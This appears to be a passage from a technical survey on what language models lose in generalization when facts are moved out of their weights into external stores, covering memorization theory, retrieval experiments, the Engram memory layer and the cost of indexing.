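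## What does separating the stores cost in generalization?

Moving particular facts out of a model's weights could have three kinds of cost, and researchers have measured some much better than others:

- **Accuracy.** Remembering odd cases may be part of a general skill. Researchers have measured this in small models and found little or no loss on tests of language understanding.
- **Reasoning.** A model can only use stored facts that it fetches. Researchers have hardly measured what it loses by not having the others in its weights.
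- **Expense.** Someone has to mark the facts, search for them, and rebuild the index when the model changes. Researchers have measured parts of the first two, but not the cost of rebuilding.

Some models with an extra memory even reason better than models of the same size without one. But most of the evidence for such gains comes from models that could still learn facts in the rest of their weights, and adding a store is easier than taking the facts out of those weights.

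### Why a learner may need its odd cases

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner sometimes has to memorize individual examples to do well on new ones. (He is not the Feldman whose group built Co-LMLM.) He treated data as a mixture of many groups, such as species in a collection of bird photographs. A few groups are common, and many others, the "long tail," are each very rare.

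Suppose half of all bird photographs show common species, and 1,000 rare species share the other half equally. Each rare species then accounts for one photograph in 2,000. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, about 607 of the rare species won't appear, 303 will appear once, and 90 will appear more than once. Suppose also that knowing the name of one rare species gives no clue to the name of another.

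A program that learns only recurring patterns will ignore the 303 species that were photographed only once. Each makes up a tiny share of future photographs, but together they make up about 15%, and the program will get nearly all of these wrong. A program that memorized the 303 names could get them right.

The benefit of memorizing depends on the shape of the tail. With a million rare species instead of 1,000, about 500 would appear once in training. Memorizing them would be almost useless, because together they would make up only 0.025% of future photographs.

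The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text have supported the theory, although it is unclear how well its assumptions fit more typical data. Memorizing also has a drawback, because a learner can't tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one during training, as *SoK* (2023) explains. A program that memorizes its only photograph of a rare warbler will also memorize a sparrow mislabelled as a warbler. Sun and colleagues' model of the neocortex likewise got worse at new cases when it absorbed too much noise.

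Vitaly Feldman's argument implies that a learner must keep its odd cases somewhere, but not that it must keep them in the weights. An external store could hold the 303 photographs and supply a name whenever a new picture resembled one of them. Someone who found the mislabelled sparrow could delete it. But the search would have to recognize the same species from another angle and in different light, which itself requires generalization.

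Rare examples may be harder to combine when they are kept in an external store. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. With an external store, the system would have to retrieve each relevant example before the model could combine them.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* defines a label as memorized if a model gives it after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without that example. A program could memorize the labels of all 303 photographs in this sense without recording which ones it had seen.

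### What happens when memorized text is removed

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tests the overlap between memory and skill by editing a trained model. The researchers removed directions in the weights that matter for a few memorized texts but have little effect on most other texts. The edited model became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts unaided, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text provided to it.

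In one sample output, the original model was given part of the "save for later" notice from a news website and recited the rest. The edited model continued with "item is currently saved to", which is fluent but not the memorized text. A rival method for removing memorized text left the model repeating the word "measure". In another sample, the edited model continued a list of numbers that rose in steps of ten. It usually added ten, but it jumped from 008 to 019 and later from 059 to 071.

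Arithmetic may have gotten worse because models do it partly with narrow, specialized parts of the network, much as people learn multiplication tables by heart. It is therefore unclear which store should hold "7 × 8 = 56". The product is a particular fact, but a model that had to look it up would be slow at long calculations.

The experiment may overestimate how much separation harms generalization. The model had learned arithmetic with those parts of its weights available, and the researchers removed them without replacing them. A model that kept facts elsewhere from the start might learn arithmetic differently.

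### When a question needs two facts

Nearest neighbour language models search a store before predicting each word. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested them on tasks ranging from judging the sentiment of a text to answering questions that need several facts. The store helped when a pattern in the input was enough to determine the answer, but the models struggled to combine pieces of information and still got answers wrong when given perfect search results.

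The design of these models suggests why. The store only changes the probabilities of the next word, and the retrieved passages never enter the model's input. Suppose someone asks whether the Marl Bridge opened before the town's railway station. One stored passage gives 1934 for the bridge and another gives 1921 for the station. Each passage makes its own year more likely as the next word, but the right answer is "no", which neither passage contains. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model would have both passages in its input and could compare the dates. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this design than against external stores in general.

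Some questions are difficult even for a system that can read what it finds. To answer "Who was mayor when the Marl Bridge opened?", it has to find the year the bridge opened, 1934, and then search for the mayor in that year. A search based on the original question is likely to miss a list of mayors, because the list probably doesn't mention the bridge. If each search succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time.

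If both facts were in the weights, the model could in principle answer in one step. Its early layers could find the year, and its later layers could use the year to find the mayor. A model that stores facts outside its weights can't do this.

Ordinary models are also often bad at combining facts they learned separately. *The Two-Hop Curse*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, found that models trained on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" fail to learn that A leads to C, a result cited in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). Models do sometimes succeed. In one experiment, they learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They could then answer in German when a prompt asked for a reply from Latent's AI. But success rates in such experiments are usually low, and a chain of simple associations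 may explain this success.

Separating the stores may harm generalization less on questions that a model can break into written steps. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained models to mark each step of an answer as either recalling knowledge or reasoning about it. The models did better on several tests, and users could more easily see which step had gone wrong. The facts still came from the weights, but the method resembles looking them up, because the model writes out each fact before using it.

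Separating the stores may hurt generalization more when nothing in the question suggests what to look up. An engineer reading a plan for a new bridge may suddenly remember that the same type of cable failed elsewhere. A model with that fact in its weights might make the connection without searching for it, but if the fact is in a separate store, something has to prompt the model to search. The agents that could state a user's nut allergy but still recommended macarons failed this way. That test didn't compare them with models that had the same facts in their weights, so it doesn't show how much separation hurts generalization.

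The experiments with limited memory models do not close this gap. Zhao and colleagues say reasoning across several facts is outside their method's current scope, and Feldman and colleagues mainly tested questions that ask for a single fact.

### Using an old experience in a new way

A store can also let a model use information in ways it couldn't if that information were only in its weights. Lampinen and colleagues compare this with early experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right places when they were later hungry or thirsty. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas prevents it in some experiments but not in others.

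Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models usually learn a fact in a form suited to the task at hand. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" The same model can answer both questions when the sentence is in its input, so the second question becomes easy if a system can find the original sentence and show it to the model again.

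To test this, the researchers trained small networks from scratch, some with a store and some without. They made sure the model's input always included at least one earlier document or episode with the necessary information, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. They call this *oracle retrieval* and used it instead of building a search system.

| Task | What the test required | Ordinary model | With oracle retrieval |
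|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Reversing relations it had met in only one direction | Close to zero | Very good |
| Codebooks | Using code symbols it had seen defined but had never used | Close to zero | Very good |
| Facts in natural-looking text | Reversals, two-step inferences and similar questions | Fairly good when associations gave hints, worse otherwise | Somewhat better |
| Mazes | Reaching objects it had passed but had never been sent to | Low | Better, but far from perfect |

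The reversal task used 1,000 invented things and 20 relations, each paired with its reverse, such as "is fiercer than" and "is meeker than". The models were given all 20,000 forward statements and 19,800 of the reversed ones, then tested on the other 200.

The codebook task shows most clearly that an ordinary model can have the knowledge and skills a task requires and still fail. Each of the 4,096 codebooks assigned codes to the same 40 symbols. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of every coding exercise but kept them in the definitions. The ordinary model could recite the definitions and use the left-out symbols correctly when given the definition, but it couldn't use them from memory.

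Even perfect ("oracle") retrieval worked well only after suitable training. About one in eight of the reversal training examples contained a relation in both directions, so the model could practise using one part of a document to work out another. Without these examples, the model with oracle retrieval got only about 12% of the reversals right. After a similar change, it got about 6% right on the codebook test. Apparently, adding a store doesn't by itself teach a model to use what it retrieves.

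The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. Training an ordinary model on much larger batches of text didn't help, and neither did retrieving irrelevant documents.

These results show what a store could add if the search never failed, because the researchers deliberately avoided the search problem. The necessary document also always existed, so the models never had to recognize when one was missing. The models with retrieval trained on the same documents as the others, so they could also learn the facts in their weights.

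Instead of using a store, developers can write out the reversals and other consequences of each fact and train the model on those too. The model then doesn't have to search when someone asks a question, but the developers have to guess which consequences will matter. Keeping the original sentence in a store postpones that choice. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to work best together.

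### A memory table that improved reasoning

Engram, the memory layer that looks up recent phrases in large tables, improved reasoning more than recall of obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues compared models that used the same amount of computation per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The first two models in the table below also had the same total size, 26.7 billion weights. The researchers made room for Engram in the second by removing some of the experts from its mixture of experts. The third had a larger memory and 39.5 billion weights in total.

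| Test | No Engram | 5.7 billion weights in Engram | 18.5 billion weights in Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

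Cheng and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The five-point gain on BBH is less likely to be, especially since scores also rose on nearly all the other tests.

The likely explanation is that, with the tables, the early layers don't have to identify names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". The fifth layer's internal states in the model with Engram were most like those of about the twelfth layer in the model without it, which left more layers for the rest of the problem. Engram may also make it easier to keep track of long texts. The researchers chose versions of the two models that predicted ordinary text equally well, then tested them on finding several items hidden in a long text. Accuracy was 97.0% with Engram and 84.2% without it.

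PopQA scores barely changed in the equal-sized comparison, but blocking Engram in a trained model destroyed much of its factual knowledge. The tables may have taken over facts and phrases that the rest of the network would otherwise have handled, without adding many new facts. That would support a central idea of the two-store proposal, that moving some memorization into a separate store leaves the network more room for general skills.

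Too much memory is also a problem. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied how they divided the "spare" weights (those a model doesn't use for a given token) between Engram and the experts. They tested models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, keeping computation fixed at each size. Prediction was best when Engram had about 20–25% of the spare weights. In the larger model, this lowered the average prediction loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average. With about 60% of the spare weights in Engram, the models did no better than with none. Looking things up can replace some computation, but a model also needs enough capacity to work out what depends on context.

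The best split for prediction may not be the best for remembering what the model has read, and Engram's gains in reasoning don't make the model better at recognizing text it has seen before.

### Language skills without the facts

Limited memory models test separation more directly because their training discourages them from learning the marked facts at all. Both research groups compared these models with ordinary ones on the same five multiple-choice tests of common sense, everyday situations and easy school science. The table gives the average scores, and random guessing would average 30.7%.

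| Models compared | Weights | Training text | Ordinary model | Facts kept outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 million | Wikipedia | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 382 million | Wikipedia | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| Feldman and colleagues | 135 million | Wikipedia | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Feldman and colleagues | 360 million | Wikipedia | 41.8% | 40.6% |
| Feldman and colleagues | 360 million | Web text | 55.0% | 55.1% |

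Keeping facts outside the weights made little difference to generalization, except in the larger of Feldman and colleagues' Wikipedia models, which lost 1.2 points. Separation probably doesn't lower scores in general, because Feldman and colleagues also rebuilt Zhao and colleagues' design at the same size, and it scored 42.1%, slightly above the ordinary model.

The Wikipedia models are a weak test, however, because even the ordinary ones scored only 6 to 11 points above guessing and so had little skill to lose. The models trained on web text are more informative because they scored about 24 points above guessing. Their averages were equal, but the model with outside facts was about two points better at common-sense questions and about two points worse at easy science questions. The lower science score might reflect missing facts, but the gap is small and the two results point in opposite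 directions.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and none of the tests requires a long chain of reasoning. A public model with the same design and 360 million weights, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, scored 61.4% on the same tests. Nobody has shown whether a model that capable, let alone a much larger one, could store its facts outside its weights without losing ability.

### How stored examples help with rare words

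Grammar is among the most general kinds of knowledge, but stored examples can help with it when the words are rare. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) gave language models pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, and counted a model as right if it gave that sentence a higher probability. A pair might be "The dulcimers are old" and "The dulcimers is old". People can apply the rule to an unfamiliar noun, but models often make more mistakes when the words are rare.

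They tested two ordinary models, then used the nearest neighbour method to add a store of training text to each. The table shows the results for the larger model, GPT-2 XL. On average, the rare words occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the training text and the common ones more than 10,000 times.

| Type of sentence | Rare words, no store | Rare words, with store | Common words, no store | Common words, with store |
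|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 71% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Questions with "who", "what" and similar words | 69% | 74% | 93% | 93% |
| Relative clauses | 41% | 70% | 89% | 95% |

For relative clauses with rare words, the model without a store did worse than guessing. Adding the store cut the gap between rare and common words from 48 percentage points to 25, but it didn't close the gap for any type of sentence.

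A smaller model, trained on 50 million words of text suitable for children, also improved on rare words, but its accuracy on "who" and "what" questions with common words fell from 92% to 88%. Stored examples can reduce accuracy when the model has already learned the rule well.

The most useful examples had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. When Liu and Kim searched only for sentences with similar meanings, the store usually didn't help and sometimes made the model much worse. A two-store system needs sentences about the same bridge and event, however they are worded, to judge whether it has seen a fact about the Marl Bridge. But it may need a sentence with the same structure about something entirely different to help with an unusual sentence, so a single search method may not do both well.

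The store again supplemented what the weights had learned, and the study covers only three types of English sentence and two older models. It shows that particular examples can support a general skill, but not that a model could learn grammar if those examples were kept only in a store.

### The cost of marking, searching and rebuilding

Moving facts out of the weights starts with deciding which words are facts. For Co-LMLM, Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the facts in 60,000 documents and used the results to train two smaller models, which then annotated all of Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text.

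The researchers later had another language model check 790 annotations. It found that 89% marked a real fact not already marked in the same document, but only 76% were correct in every respect, including the attached question and answer. Almost a third of the faulty annotations marked something that wasn't a real fact. Training on these could teach a model to search when it doesn't need to.

Retrieval takes time and storage too. Co-LMLM forms a query in about 2.2 milliseconds because it uses the model's internal state. A version that first wrote its query as a question took 28.6 milliseconds and scored lower on all five tests of factual knowledge. Neither time includes the search itself. The largest store's 2.2 billion keys take up about 211 gigabytes when compressed to 96 bytes each, compared with less than one gigabyte for the model.

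Engram's lookups slow the model less. A computer can work out from the text alone which rows it will need and fetch them before the model reaches the memory layer. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory, the model produced at most 2.8% fewer tokens per second. However, that figure isn't for a store with readable entries and sources.

The cost of rebuilding an index is still unknown. Co-LMLM's keys are internal states of the model, and further training changes those states, so new queries may no longer match the old keys. A developer could make new keys by running the updated model over the annotated text again, but would have to process the whole collection after every significant update. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt an index after such training. Lampinen and colleagues faced a small version of the problem in one maze experiment,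 where the stored memories were internal states from earlier in training. They suspect this made the memories somewhat harder to use.

Zhao and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem. Its queries are words, and a separate encoder compares them with the entries, so the keys stay the same when the language model changes. Co-LMLM answers more questions correctly, but keys that outlast the model may be worth some loss of accuracy in a record of what a system has seen over many years.
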